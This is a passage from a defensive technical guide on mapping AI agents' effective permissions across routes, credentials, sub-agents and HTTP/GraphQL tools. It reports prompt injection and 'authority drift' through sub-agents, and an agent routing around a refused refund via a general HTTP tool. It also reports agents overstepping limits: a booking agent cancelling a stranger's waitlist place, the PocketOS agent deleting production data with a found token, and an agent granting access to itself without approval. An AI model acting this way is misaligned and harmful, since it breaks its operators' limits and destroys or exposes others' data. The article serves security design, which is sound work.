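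### What the standards leave undecided

The shop can't determine from any of these standards whether Dana's agent may issue an $80 refund. Silverlock notes that MCP's authorization layer defines no policy for individual tools or their arguments, so the harness or the tool server has to enforce one. An MCP server may require different scopes for different arguments, such as a special scope for refunds above $50, but its developers have to define and code that rule themselves.

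Dhamsania goes further and says MCP never standardized how to prove who is calling or what the caller may access. This is largely right about access, but the claim about identity is too strong for the current revision of MCP, which has detailed rules for issuing and validating tokens.

The standards also don't specify who may act for whom. Token exchange provides an optional "may_act" claim that names a party allowed to act for the token's subject, but somebody still has to choose that party. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft whose April version expired in November, proposes common rules for describing actors but deliberately leaves this choice to local policy. McGuinness also warns against inferring the actor from the client ID, the name under which an application registered with the authorization server. Several agents may share one registration, so a log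 containing only the client ID could fail to distinguish the shop's support agent from its stock agent.

Agents that work while their users are away pose another problem, because MCP authorization assumes that a person approves access in a browser. MCP's two lead maintainers acknowledge this assumption in *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026). They list a standard way to recognize agents' identities and to delegate narrower authority to sub-agents as future work. Until that work is done, a nightly agent may well run on a long-lived key, with no user for the order service to check.

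### Layers of authority and sub-agents

A tool call can involve more parties than a user and an agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a September 2026 review of 89 sources, arranges them in a five-layer principal hierarchy. With the shop's equivalents, the layers are:

- **Layer 0, the human user:** Dana, or a customer in the chat.
- **Layer 1, the operator:** the shop, which chooses the tools, sets the policies and supplies the credentials.
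- **Layer 2, the orchestrator:** the support agent, which interprets the request and plans the work.
- **Layer 3, the sub-agents:** any further agents that the support agent starts, such as one that handles returns.
- **Layer 4, the tool endpoints:** the order service and anything else that carries out operations or returns data.

Authority should pass down these layers and get narrower at each step. Information also travels back up, as when the text of an order note from Layer 4 enters the agent's input. Prompt injection exploits this by getting the agent to treat text from the bottom layer as though it carried the user's authority.

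The review treats the human user as the source of legitimate authority. This view fits Dana's lookup better than a customer's refund, because the shop owns the money and a customer has no authority to pay it out. For the refund tool, the customer's identity determines which orders are eligible, and the authority to refund them comes from Layer 1.

The narrowing of permissions tends to fail when an agent hands work to a sub-agent. In the review's example, a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains planted text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the original task was read-only. The sub-agent's tool has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service receives the identity of the calling program, but not the fact that the user asked only for a summary. The review's term for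 this widening of permissions is "authority drift".

Token exchange can prevent a sub-agent from making an unwanted payment. The first agent could obtain a token that keeps the user as subject, names the sub-agent as actor and allows only reading. The payment service would then refuse the payment. The standard permits this narrowing but doesn't require it, so the result depends on the authorization server's policy.

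When the actor changes, the new token can record the previous actor by nesting one "act" claim inside another. Jones and colleagues allow services to base access decisions only on the current actor and the token's top-level claims, and earlier actors are recorded only for information. Any limits on the sub-agent therefore have to be in the new token itself, not implied by the nested names. Exchange also creates no lasting link between the old and new tokens, so revoking the first agent's token may leave the sub-agent's token working.

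For longer chains, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the exchange standard has no interoperable rules for preserving and validating the chain over successive exchanges. Their draft proposal defines six ways to do this. For now, the shop's map should have a separate row for each sub-agent that can reach the order service, showing the credential that sub-agent presents.

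### Identity the model cannot write

All of this depends on the names in the credential being true, so they must come from a source the model can't alter. In the shop's refund tool, the harness takes the customer's identity from the login. Suppose a developer instead added a "customer" argument for the model to fill in. A customer could write, "I'm asking for my mother, who is customer 2207," and the model might enter that number. The tool would compare the order's customer with 2207, find a match and issue the refund, so the check would still run but wouldn't stop one customer from getting a refund on another's order.

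The same applies to other facts that a policy relies on, such as the purpose of a request or whether a supervisor approved it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns about policies whose inputs come from the model they are meant to govern. The model can choose the order number and propose an amount because the tool can check both, but it shouldn't supply the identity or approval that the tool checks them against.

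In Silverlock's design, a separate component issues the credential before the agent starts, and the harness keeps the key that proves possession, so the model never receives it. The components that enforce the limits also produce the activity log. The agent's account of what it did can supplement the log but can't replace it, because planted text that changes the agent's actions can also change its account of them.

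### How much of the user's access an agent should get

Scott argues that agents should count as lower-trust identities that don't automatically inherit all of their users' access, because an agent may finish a task in a way nobody foresaw when granting the permissions. He also thinks permissions should expire when the work ends. In the shop, these limits would reduce what a planted instruction can cost from $500 per refund to $100.

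The argument for full delegation is that an agent is useful because its user doesn't have to plan every step. Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots depend on the accounts people connect to them, and few people could list in advance which emails or bookings a request will involve. Tight limits can also backfire. Silverlock recalls Windows User Account Control, which asked for confirmation so often that people clicked through without reading. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that tired users will choose a broad "remember my approval" option, which may give the agent more access than a moderate limit would have.

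As a compromise, the review proposes varying the controls with the risk. An agent would do low-risk reading with a narrow token and a log, a server would check medium-risk operations, and the user would give fresh approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Silverlock would use human approval more sparingly, mainly for changes to task templates and a few high-risk actions.

These arguments are based on experience and design, and none includes a measurement of how much less useful an agent is when it has less access than its user. The ToolFence tests give a rough indication for one kind of restriction: limits on individual calls reduced task completion only slightly when there was no attack.

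Lower limits seem reasonable for the shop. A supervisor who needs to refund $300 can do it on the website, so capping the agent at $100 adds a little time to a few orders. The same policy would be more of a hindrance in a personal assistant, because users want it to work across all their accounts. For that kind of agent, it makes more sense to allow wide reading within the user's own permissions and restrict what the agent can send, buy or delete.

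## Finding every route to the same operation

The author of a map should start from the operation, such as a refund, and work backwards to everything that can cause it. A search that starts from the agent's list of tools will miss some routes. Suppose the shop has a nightly job that issues the refunds listed in a file. The job isn't one of the agent's tools, but the agent can cause a refund if it can write to the file.

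### Working backwards from the operation

The search has four steps:

1. List every interface through which the service performs the operation. For a refund, these might be the order service's API, a page for staff, a file import and the database itself.
2. List every credential that each interface accepts.
3. List every tool, sub-agent and scheduled job that can present each credential, and everything that can write to the messages or files it acts on.
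4. For each path that leads back to the agent, list the checks along the way.

A path is a dead end if it leads only to inputs that the agent can't change. For instance, the shop's staff page requires a staff login, which neither the agent nor any program it can instruct has. The author should record the dead end and the evidence for it, because someone may later give the agent a browser with a saved login.

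Each interface needs its own entry because a limit in one may be missing from another. The Hacker News describes a case that ABC News first reported in August 2026. A man had an agent running OpenClaw with the model Opus 4.6 book him a gym class. The agent reserved classes months further ahead than the gym's site allowed. Without being asked, it also tested whether it could cancel another member's place on a waitlist. The test removed the person at the top of the list, and the agent told the man it couldn't put that person back.

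The security company Aikido built a test system with the same two flaws, in which only the web page enforces a seven-day booking window. A permission map that listed "book a class up to seven days ahead" would be accurate for the web page but not for the API behind it.

A service may also offer the same tools with different credentials. Buildkite, which makes software for building and testing code, announces a second address for its MCP server in *Remote MCP Server API access token support is now available (Preview)*. The first address uses OAuth's interactive sign-in. The second accepts an API access token and is meant for agents that run in the background. The tools are the same, but a token may have broader scopes than the user's sign-in would give, so each address needs its own row in the map.

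Sometimes the credential changes partway along the route. Cloudflare's *Service token support for MCP server portals* (2026) describes a portal through which agents can use several MCP servers. A server behind the portal can require each user's own OAuth grant. A bot that connects with a service token can't supply one, so an administrator can turn the requirement off. The portal then uses an admin credential. Looking only at the bot's token would miss this credential, which determines what the server allows.

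Step 3 is the easiest to end too early. After finding that the nightly job holds a suitable credential, the author still has to check where the job gets its instructions, who can write there, and whether the agent can influence any of those writers.

### Restrictions intersect and permissions add up

A request has to pass every check on its route, so the checks on one route combine by intersection. The agent needs only one route that works, so the routes combine by union:

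**effective authority = R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ**

**each route R = C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₖ**

Each C is the set of requests that one check lets through, and the service's own check of the credential counts as one of these checks. Each R is the set of requests that pass all the checks on one route. ∪ means union, so a request is within the agent's effective authority if at least one route allows it. Adding a check can shrink only the sets for routes that include it, and the agent's effective authority never shrinks when a route is added.

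AWS session policies illustrate both halves of the rule. A program can take on a role, which is an identity with its own permissions, and attach a session policy that narrows them. AWS explains that the resulting permissions are the intersection of the two, so a role that can read and delete files can only read them under a read-only session policy. But if the agent can also use the full role directly, its permissions are the union of {read} and {read, delete}, so it can still delete files. AWS advises developers to use the narrowed credentials, rather than the role's permissions directly, for work on customers' resources.

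The shop's support agent started with two routes to a refund. Suppose the shop has since added a billing sub-agent, to which the support agent can pass disputes. It has also given the support agent a small tool that adds lines to the nightly job's file, so that refunds don't get lost when the order service is down. The search now finds four routes:

| Route | Credential | Checks | Refunds allowed |
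|---|---|---|---|
| Refund tool | Refund credential | The tool's code compares the customer and the amount | The signed-in customer's orders, up to $100 per call |
| HTTP tool | Backend credential | The order service accepts any refund with this credential | Any order, any amount |
| Billing sub-agent | Billing credential | The sub-agent's refund tool looks for an open dispute and compares the amount with $250 | Any disputed order, up to $250 per call |
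| Nightly job | The job's own credential | The job's code compares the amount with the price paid | Any order, up to the price paid |

The agent might try to refund $180 on another customer's order, which cost $200 and isn't in dispute. The refund tool would reject this because both the customer and the amount are wrong, and the billing sub-agent's tool would reject it because there is no dispute. The nightly job would pay it, so the refund is still within the agent's effective authority.

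Removing the HTTP tool wouldn't restore the $100 cap. The agent could still get any order refunded in full by adding a line to the file, although the money wouldn't go out until the overnight job ran. The shop's staff might not think of that job as part of the agent, because they wrote it years earlier for their own use and it contains no language model.

A check limits the total only if it is on every route. If such a check allows the set of refunds S, then (R₁ ∩ S) ∪ (R₂ ∩ S) = (R₁ ∪ R₂) ∩ S, which can't be larger than S. All four routes end at the order service, so a limit there could be this check if it applied to all four credentials.

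Refunds can also add up across routes. If the billing sub-agent has no record of earlier refunds, a customer with a disputed order could receive $100 through the refund tool and another $250 through the sub-agent. A limit on the total refunded per order therefore has to count refunds from every route.

### Counting what coding agents can do

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) counted what the coding agents Codex (OpenAI), Gemini CLI (Google) and OpenCode (open source) could do through all their routes. The researchers listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project's folder or reading a file of credentials, across seven themes ranging from files and networks to identity and business records.

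Each outcome has a definition of success that doesn't depend on the tool, much like the operations in a permission map. For example, updating a program's stored code doesn't count as changing its running version unless the running program also changes.

Chen and colleagues tested 13 configurations: three of Codex, two of OpenCode and eight of Gemini CLI. The eight were four modes, each with and without a second model that reviews the agent's actions. They read the source code of specific versions to find routes, and tried the operations in controlled environments with synthetic data and credentials. They supplied the approvals themselves, so the study measures what an approval makes possible, not how often a reviewer would give one.

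For each outcome, they looked for the minimal sufficient coalitions, which are groups of participants that can bring about the outcome together but would fail if any member dropped out. In their example, a bank's case handler wants to compensate a client. If the handler has no access to payments, no coalition exists. If the handler can pay directly, the handler alone is a coalition. If a reviewer must approve every payment, the coalition is the handler and the reviewer.

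The study uses three measures:

- System Authority is the share of the 599 outcomes that a configuration can bring about at all.
- Authority Separation is the number of participants in the smallest coalition for an outcome, averaged over the outcomes that the configuration can bring about.
- Principal Authority measures one participant. The participant scores 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 if the smallest coalition that includes it has two members, 1/3 if that coalition has three, and 0 if no coalition includes it. The measure is the average over all 599 outcomes.

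In the Codex mode called Ask, the agent could bring about 318 outcomes alone and another 279 with the user's approval. The remaining two were impossible. The measures are therefore:

- System Authority = (318 + 279) / 599 = 0.997
- Authority Separation = (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597 = 1.467
- the agent's Principal Authority = (318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764

In Full Access mode, the agent could bring about all 599 outcomes alone, so all three measures equal 1. The mode made only two new outcomes possible. Its larger effect was that 279 outcomes no longer needed a second participant.

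The number of participants needed for an outcome depends on the route that requires the fewest, which is another form of the union rule. If one route needs no approval, the agent can reach the outcome alone, no matter how many other routes require the user to click "allow".

#### Two modes called Plan

OpenCode and Gemini CLI both have a mode called Plan, for preparing work before carrying it out. OpenCode's Plan mode restricts the file-editing tool, but its agent keeps a shell, a general-purpose tool for running commands, and can hand work to sub-agents that also have one. Chen and colleagues found that this mode could produce the same 537 outcomes as the normal Build mode, and that a single agent could produce each one without the user's involvement.

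Gemini CLI's Plan mode removed the shell tool itself, which most of the outcomes depended on, and the number of outcomes fell from 552 in the other modes to 76. OpenCode's restriction closed one route to changing a file but left others open. Both restrictions are real and would look reasonable in a table of tools.

The fall to 76 probably overstates how much a shell matters in other settings, because many of the outcomes are things people normally do with command-line programs. In the shop, the HTTP tool plays the same role as the shell. An agent limited to 76 outcomes, as in Gemini CLI's result, can't do most of the work people want from a coding agent, though that is acceptable in a planning mode.

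#### Reviewers and sub-agents

Adding a reviewing model changes the number of participants but not the number of outcomes. Gemini CLI's Default mode required the user's confirmation for 473 of its 552 outcomes, while Yolo, its most permissive mode, required it for seven. In Default, Authority Separation was 1.857 without the reviewing model and 2.837 with it. In Yolo, adding the reviewing model raised it from 1.013 to 1.993. All 552 outcomes remained possible in both modes.

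Adding another agent doesn't necessarily add a check. Chen and colleagues distinguish separation, in which the new agent must take part in the operation, from replication, in which it can perform the operation alone. Codex's sub-agents have the same score as its main agent, 0.764 in Ask mode. OpenCode's Explore sub-agent, which is supposed to look through code, could produce all 537 outcomes alone. Gemini CLI's Investigator scored only 0.115 without the reviewing model, because it could do little except read. The shop's billing sub-agent is a case of replication, since it can issue refunds that the support agent's refund tool would reject, without anyone else's agreement.

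A permission map may need separate rows for a model that reviews requests. In Codex's Auto mode, a model called Guardian approves requests in place of the user. Its "read-only" profile restricted only access to files. Guardian could bring about 134 outcomes by itself. Most were reads, but others changed things the profile didn't cover, such as the settings of a running shell.

#### How far to trust the counts

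The results apply to versions from August 2026, and these products change quickly. If the researchers missed a route, the true number of possible outcomes can only be higher, and the number of required participants can only be lower. Missing a route in a permission map likewise always makes the agent look safer than it is.

The measures also treat every outcome as equally important, so clearing a terminal's screen counts as much as reading a password. They treat a reviewer who approves everything the same as a careful one, although Chen and colleagues note that people accept most permission prompts. These problems affect the comparison of the two Plan modes least, because it depends on which outcomes remain possible and not on how careful anyone is.

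### Rules that apply to one channel

Some services let an administrator write rules for requests that arrive by a particular route. Such a rule belongs in the row for that route, but people can easily mistake it for a limit on the agent.

AWS runs several MCP servers for its customers. One of them has a tool that can carry out any operation in AWS's APIs, which number more than 15,000. To let customers treat agents differently from people, AWS attaches two facts to each request that one of these servers sends on. AWS calls such facts context keys, and policies can use them as conditions:

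- `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true when the request came through an MCP server that AWS manages.
- `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` contains the name of that server.

One sample policy allows reading files in Amazon's S3 storage but denies deleting them if the first key is true. The rule works as intended for an agent that uses the managed server. But AWS notes that the server acts with the caller's own credentials, so the same person or agent may still be able to delete files by using those credentials outside the server.

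AWS's own pages are clear about which requests carry the mark:

| How the request gets to AWS | Context keys | Does the rule against deletion apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Through an MCP server that AWS manages | AWS adds them to every call the server makes to another AWS service | Yes |
| Through an MCP server that the customer runs | None | No |
| Directly, from a shell or a script | None | No |

Customers who run their own server can have it attach tags when it assumes a role, then write policies that check for those tags. According to AWS, callers can't forge the context keys because AWS adds them itself, but the tags are only as reliable as the server's code. AWS also warns that coding assistants can call its services directly through a shell, and that neither the keys nor the tags distinguish those calls from a person's.

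A rule's wording determines what happens to requests without the mark. The rule against deletion does not apply to them. Another AWS sample, for the container service EKS, allows operations that come through the EKS server and denies them if the server's name is anything else. AWS counts a missing name as a mismatch, so the sample also denies direct requests, even if another policy allows them. The map's author should therefore find out what happens to a request with no mark, since AWS warns that its global keys are not present in every request.

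A rule can also stop working without anyone changing it. Some customers used to block the AWS MCP Server by denying an action called `aws-mcp:InvokeMcp`. AWS now says that such rules no longer work and that customers must use the context keys instead. A map that still listed the old rule as an enforcement point would be wrong.

The software company Atlassian has similar controls for Jira, which tracks projects, and Confluence, which stores internal documents. An administrator can stop agents from reading chosen items through MCP, and Atlassian says this applies even if the user has permission to see the item in Jira. Atlassian's *Manage your own allowlist* describes another control, which limits the domains that may connect to its MCP server through OAuth but doesn't restrict connections that use an API token. Atlassian therefore leaves token connections off until an administrator enables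 them. Enabling them adds a row to the map that the allowlist doesn't restrict.

### Operations that create new routes

Creating an API token can open a route that didn't exist when the map's author did the search. So can granting access, changing a role, reading a stored password or editing a policy. An author might leave these operations out because they don't directly refund an order or open a document, but each needs its own row. After adding one, the author has to search again with the new permission included.

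TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports an incident that the security company NordLayer found with its monitoring product. An employee wanted an AI assistant to fetch information from Confluence, but the company's MCP connection appeared to block this. The employee asked whether creating an API token would provide another way to get access, and the assistant confirmed that it worked.

It isn't certain that anyone deliberately blocked those pages, and NordLayer has an interest in such stories because it sells the monitoring. Still, a map that covered only the MCP connection would have been incomplete. The company also needed a row for "create a Confluence API token", with the employee as the caller and everything the token could read as the resource.

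NordLayer's other incident involved a coding assistant that needed one access token from a configuration file. The file also held production passwords and credentials for a personnel system and a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks and sent the contents to an outside AI service each time. When a new copy of the project lacked the file, the assistant retrieved all the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords. The risk of a "Read the configuration file" row becomes clear only when the map's author lists what each of those credentials can do.

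An agent may also try to change permissions when no attacker or employee has suggested it. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who develops AI products for companies, describes a test of an agent whose job was to file access requests for somebody else to approve. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself.

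Vuppala proposes giving the agent a connection that can only check who has access. A separate provisioning service holds the credential for changing access, which the agent never sees. The service acts only on an approval in the workflow's records, and it takes the account, dashboard and level of access from those records, not from the agent's message. Granting access then requires what Chen and colleagues call a coalition, in this case of the agent and the approver. Vuppala points out that the approval record would mean nothing if the agent could click its own "approve" button, since the agent could then grant access alone.

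His article describes one test and a design but gives no data on how often agents do this. A permission map can be made without that figure because it records whether the agent could grant access, not how likely it is to try.

Some operations change who counts as the caller. Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) gives the example of a function that adds a recovery email to an account and sends a password-reset link to the new address. The original code didn't check that the requester owned the account. The corrected version checks ownership against the signed-in session, as the shop's refund tool does.

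The shop has the same weakness in how it handles email changes. Its website lets customers change their email addresses, so the order service accepts such changes with the backend credential, and the agent can request one through the HTTP tool. Whoever controls the new address may be able to take over the customer's login. That person would then pass the refund tool's checks as the customer. The map should therefore list "Change a customer's email address" as a route to refunds, even though the change itself moves no money.

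### Does the search ever end?

Each new permission may lead to operations that grant further permissions, so the search could in principle go on forever. A result in Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) seems to confirm this. The paper adds commands to the access matrix. A typical command lets the owner of a file give another user "read" access to it. Commands can also create and delete users and files, which adds and removes rows and columns.

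The three then asked a safety question: given a starting matrix and a set of commands, can any sequence of those commands put a certain right into a cell that lacked it? They proved that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every system. In outline, a suitable set of commands can imitate any computer program, using an ever-growing matrix as its memory, so that the right appears only if the program stops. No algorithm can decide in general whether a program will stop, so none can decide in general whether the right will appear.

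The result covers all possible systems at once, so the question may still be answerable for a particular one. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman found an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change to the matrix. The question is also decidable if the matrix can't grow. For example, with three callers, four resources and two rights, there are 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 possible permissions and 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible matrices, which a computer could check one by one.

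A much shorter method is to assume that the agent keeps every permission it gains. In each round, the map's author adds every permission that the current ones make it possible to gain. The search ends when a round adds nothing, so with 24 possible permissions, at most 24 rounds can add any. The method may include combinations of permissions that the agent could never hold at the same time, but this overstates the agent's access rather than understating it.

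The 1976 result matters when an agent can create tokens or start sub-agents without limit, because the map then has no fixed number of rows. The usual remedy is to group the tokens or sub-agents. One row can cover every token that a given account can create, with the broadest permissions that any of them could have. Chen and colleagues group participants that have the same authority, and they proved that a finite set of situations is enough to calculate their two system-wide measures exactly, even if the number of agents grows without bound. For k groups and 599 outcomes, the calculation needs at most (k + 1) × 599 situations, or 1,797 for the two groups in Codex's Ask mode.

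That theorem guarantees that a suitable set exists but doesn't show how to find it, so the researchers still had to read the code and try the operations. The shop has to do similar work for its backend credential. If that credential can create new tokens, the row should list "any permission the order service can grant" until someone shows that the service issues only tokens with narrower permissions.

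## Why a general HTTP tool undoes a restricted one

The route through the HTTP tool has the fewest checks of the shop's four routes to a refund, and the $100 cap doesn't apply to it.

### A refund of $2,400

A customer signs in to the chat and asks for a $2,400 refund on order 2291, which someone else placed. The model proposes the refund, but the refund tool rejects it, so no payment request reaches the order service.

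The model then writes the same refund as an HTTP request, with the order service's address, the order number and the amount. The address is internal, so the harness attaches the backend credential. The order service accepts the credential and pays out $2,400.

| Question | Refund tool | HTTP tool |
|---|---|---|
| Did the signed-in customer place the order? | No, so the tool rejects the refund | Nothing checks |
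| Is the amount at most $100? | No, so the tool rejects the refund | Nothing checks |
| Does the credential allow refunds? | The request never gets this far | Yes, so the order service pays |

The order service is working correctly, since it also has to handle refunds from the shop's website, sometimes for a $2,400 sofa. The $100 cap exists only in the refund tool's code, which the second request bypasses.

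Even without a clever attacker, an agent trying to finish its job may treat a refusal as an obstacle and look for another way.

### Two causes, and what remains after fixing one

The HTTP tool can express any request, and the credential permits more than the odd jobs need. A request takes effect only if the tool can express it and the credential permits it:

**what the agent can do through the HTTP tool = E ∩ P**

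The agent can make any request that the tool can express and the credential permits. The HTTP tool can currently express any request, so the agent can make every request the credential permits. Restricting either the tool or the credential would stop the $2,400 refund, but the remaining dangers depend on which one is restricted.

| What the shop fixes | The $2,400 refund | What remains |
|---|---|---|
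| Only the tool, which now allows just stock and parcel lookups | The tool refuses it | The credential still permits refunds, so a mistake in the tool's rules, or another tool with the same credential, would let them through |
| Only the credential, which now permits just stock lookups | The order service refuses it | The tool can still send customer data to outside addresses, or use another credential that the agent finds |
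| Both | The tool refuses it, and the order service would too | Whatever harm the lookups themselves can do |

A narrower credential helps only if it doesn't permit the operation in question. The order service accepts the refund tool's own credential for refunds of any amount, so an HTTP tool given that credential could still issue the $2,400 refund.

### The PocketOS deletion

An incident at PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies, involved the combination of a general tool and a powerful credential. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page dates the incident to April 24, 2026.

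Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system where developers try out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It searched for an API token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and used a shell command to send Railway's API a single `volumeDelete` request.

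The volume held the production database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. Nobody had asked for it, and the agent's written rules forbade destructive actions without a request. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they disappeared too. The newest copy Crane could recover was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct them from Stripe payments, calendars and confirmation emails.

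#### The dashboard waited and the API did not

If a person had deleted the volume in Railway's dashboard, Railway would have waited 48 hours before erasing it. Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirms that the API deleted the volume immediately and offered no way to undo the deletion.

The dashboard runs on the same API, according to Railway's *Public API* page, but a reply in sungkhum's forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* explains that the dashboard used a path with a grace period and the agent's request used one without.

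Another customer had run into the same difference on April 13. In *Postgres volume lost* (2026), antjanlaban describes deleting the wrong volume through the API while trying to fix a conflict between two volumes. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard.

#### Two accounts of the token

Crane says he created the token to add and remove custom domains with Railway's command-line program, and that nothing warned him it could also delete volumes. He says Railway's tokens have no limits by operation, environment or resource, which makes every token "effectively root", or all-powerful.

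Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens were available. An account token covers everything in the account, a workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one project. Outside applications can use OAuth to get the permissions a user grants them. PocketOS had an account token, the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

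Crane's claim is too broad, because Railway describes project tokens as working in only one environment. But he has a point about operations, because Railway's page describes no way to restrict a token to, say, managing domains. If the domains belonged to the live service, which seems likely, the narrowest suitable token would have been one for production. Nothing on the page indicates that such a token couldn't delete the production volume.

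Some people online blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. According to Information Age, he replied that he hadn't given it access and that the agent had found it. That matters for assigning fault, but the row in a permission map would be the same either way, because the agent could read the file.

#### Recovery and changes

On April 27, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps its own offsite copies in case of disaster, whether or not a customer sets up backups. The API request had also made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

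Railway then changed the API to match the dashboard. According to Railway's *Changelog #0288*, volume deletions through the API now also wait 48 hours, and Abdelwahab says Railway now delays deleting the backups as well. The delay gives the owner time to notice a mistake, but it doesn't limit what a token can do, so one made for managing domains could still start the deletion.

Progress on the tokens has been slower. In August 2026, a customer asked for a read-only token in dimau's thread *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, and the accepted answer was that Railway had none. Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* lists viewer access to chosen projects, but only for applications that connect through OAuth.

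Workspace administrators on Railway have been able to see and revoke every workspace token since November, according to Railway's *Changelog #0315* (2026). Previously, only a token's creator could. A token still reaches every project in the workspace, even when the administrator has limited which projects each person can open, so Railway's *Access groups* page advises customers to treat it as equivalent to administrator access.

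Abdelwahab also recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, which has short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and he claims an agent can't "go rogue" there. According to a summary on daily.dev, Railway left the delete tools out of an MCP server it had launched, to prevent accidental data loss. That is a sensible limit on one route, but it couldn't have stopped an agent that sent its request straight to the API, because an agent can do anything that at least one of its routes permits.

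### The map PocketOS could have drawn

These three rows show the situation on the morning of April 24:

| Operation and route | Resource | Caller | Credential | Permitted action and conditions | Enforcement point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a volume, through the dashboard | Volumes the signed-in person may manage | The signed-in person | Browser login | Delete after 48 hours. The person can undo it until then | Railway's deletion queue |
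| Delete a volume, through the API from the agent's shell | Every volume in the account, including production | The account's owner | Account token, made for custom domains and kept in a file the agent can read | Delete immediately, with no undo | Railway's API, which checks only that the token's owner may delete the volume |
| Delete a volume's backups, through the same API request | All backups stored in that volume | The account's owner | The same token | Delete immediately along with the volume | None beyond the check above |

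The second row pairs "made for custom domains" with "delete immediately", which is worrying. The third row shows that the backups would be lost in the same accident they were supposed to protect against.

Most of these facts were already public. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* described the deletion as permanent, and Crane quotes the documentation's statement that wiping a volume deletes its backups. That statement was still on Railway's *Backups* page in December 2026.

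The forgotten token would have been harder to find. Someone who started with the agent's tools would have found a shell and probably stopped there. By working backwards from "delete the production volume", they could have traced the action to the API, then to the types of token it accepts, and then to every place where PocketOS kept such a token. They would still have had to search the files that the agent could read.

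This map is easy to draw in hindsight, and a small company can't list every operation its hosting provider offers. But it can start with the few that would stop the business, and deleting the production database is an obvious one.

### Narrowing the tool by host, method, path and body

The shop can keep its HTTP tool and limit which requests the tool can send. An allowlist blocks every request that isn't on it, whereas a blocklist lets through any request its author forgot to include and any operation the service adds later.

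An HTTP request has a host (the server's name), a method such as GET or POST, a path (the part of the address after the host) and sometimes a body with further data. In this example, the shop's stock and order services share one host. The parcel company has another, where the same path handles both tracking a parcel and changing its delivery address. The shop needs only two rules:

```text
GET   api.shop.example      /stock/{product number}
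      no body
POST  api.parcels.example   /parcels
      body: action = "track", number = {tracking number}
Refuse everything else.
```

Adding one part of the rules at a time shows what each part contributes:

| Parts checked | Look up stock | Refund order 2291 | Read order 2291 | Change a parcel's address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Host and method | Allowed | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
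| Host, method and path | Allowed | Refused | Refused | Allowed |
| Host, method, path and body | Allowed | Refused | Refused | Refused |

Checking the host stops the agent from sending data to hosts that aren't permitted, but it doesn't stop the refund, which goes to a permitted host. The method rule blocks the refund because refunds use POST. The agent can still read another customer's order unless the tool also checks the path. The tool can distinguish a request to track a parcel from a request to send it to a new address only by checking the body.

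The tool should compare the whole host name, since a longer address can contain an allowed host name and belong to someone else. It should also check any parameters after the path and apply its rules to the exact request it is about to send. Only the harness should be able to add a credential. If the model can write its own authorization header, it can use a token it found in a file, as PocketOS's agent did.

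These rules suit a tool that only sends HTTP requests. A shell can run many programs that open their own connections, so limiting where it can connect requires network-level controls.

### GraphQL and redirects

A rule that stops at the path is useless for many GraphQL services. GraphQL is a style of API in which the client typically sends every request to the same address and describes the operation in the body. Railway's API works this way. Asking for the account holder's name and deleting a volume have the same host, method and path:

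| Request | Host | Method | Path | Body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the account holder's name | backboard.railway.com | POST | /graphql/v2 | A query for `me` |
| Delete a volume | backboard.railway.com | POST | /graphql/v2 | A mutation, `volumeDelete` |

In GraphQL, a mutation is an operation that changes something. A filter has to parse the request body to find mutations and can't rely on the request's name, because the client chooses it. One request can contain several mutations, so the filter must check all of them. Railway adds fields to its API without changing the version number, so a list of forbidden mutations could become incomplete without any announcement.

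The safest option is for developers to write the permitted GraphQL requests in advance and let the model fill in only certain values, such as a project number, which turns the general tool into a set of narrow ones.

GraphQL can also undo a limit on the credential. Buildkite recently added a permission that lets a token retry failed jobs but not create new builds. Its *Retry jobs with narrower API token permissions* warns that full GraphQL access grants separate write permissions, so customers should disable it or make it read-only for such tokens. Even with the narrow permission, retrying certain jobs can start further builds.

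GraphQL also affects the evidence column. Railway can deny a request but still return HTTP status 200, which normally means success, and put the refusal in a list of errors in the reply. A tester who looks only at the status could record a working check as missing.

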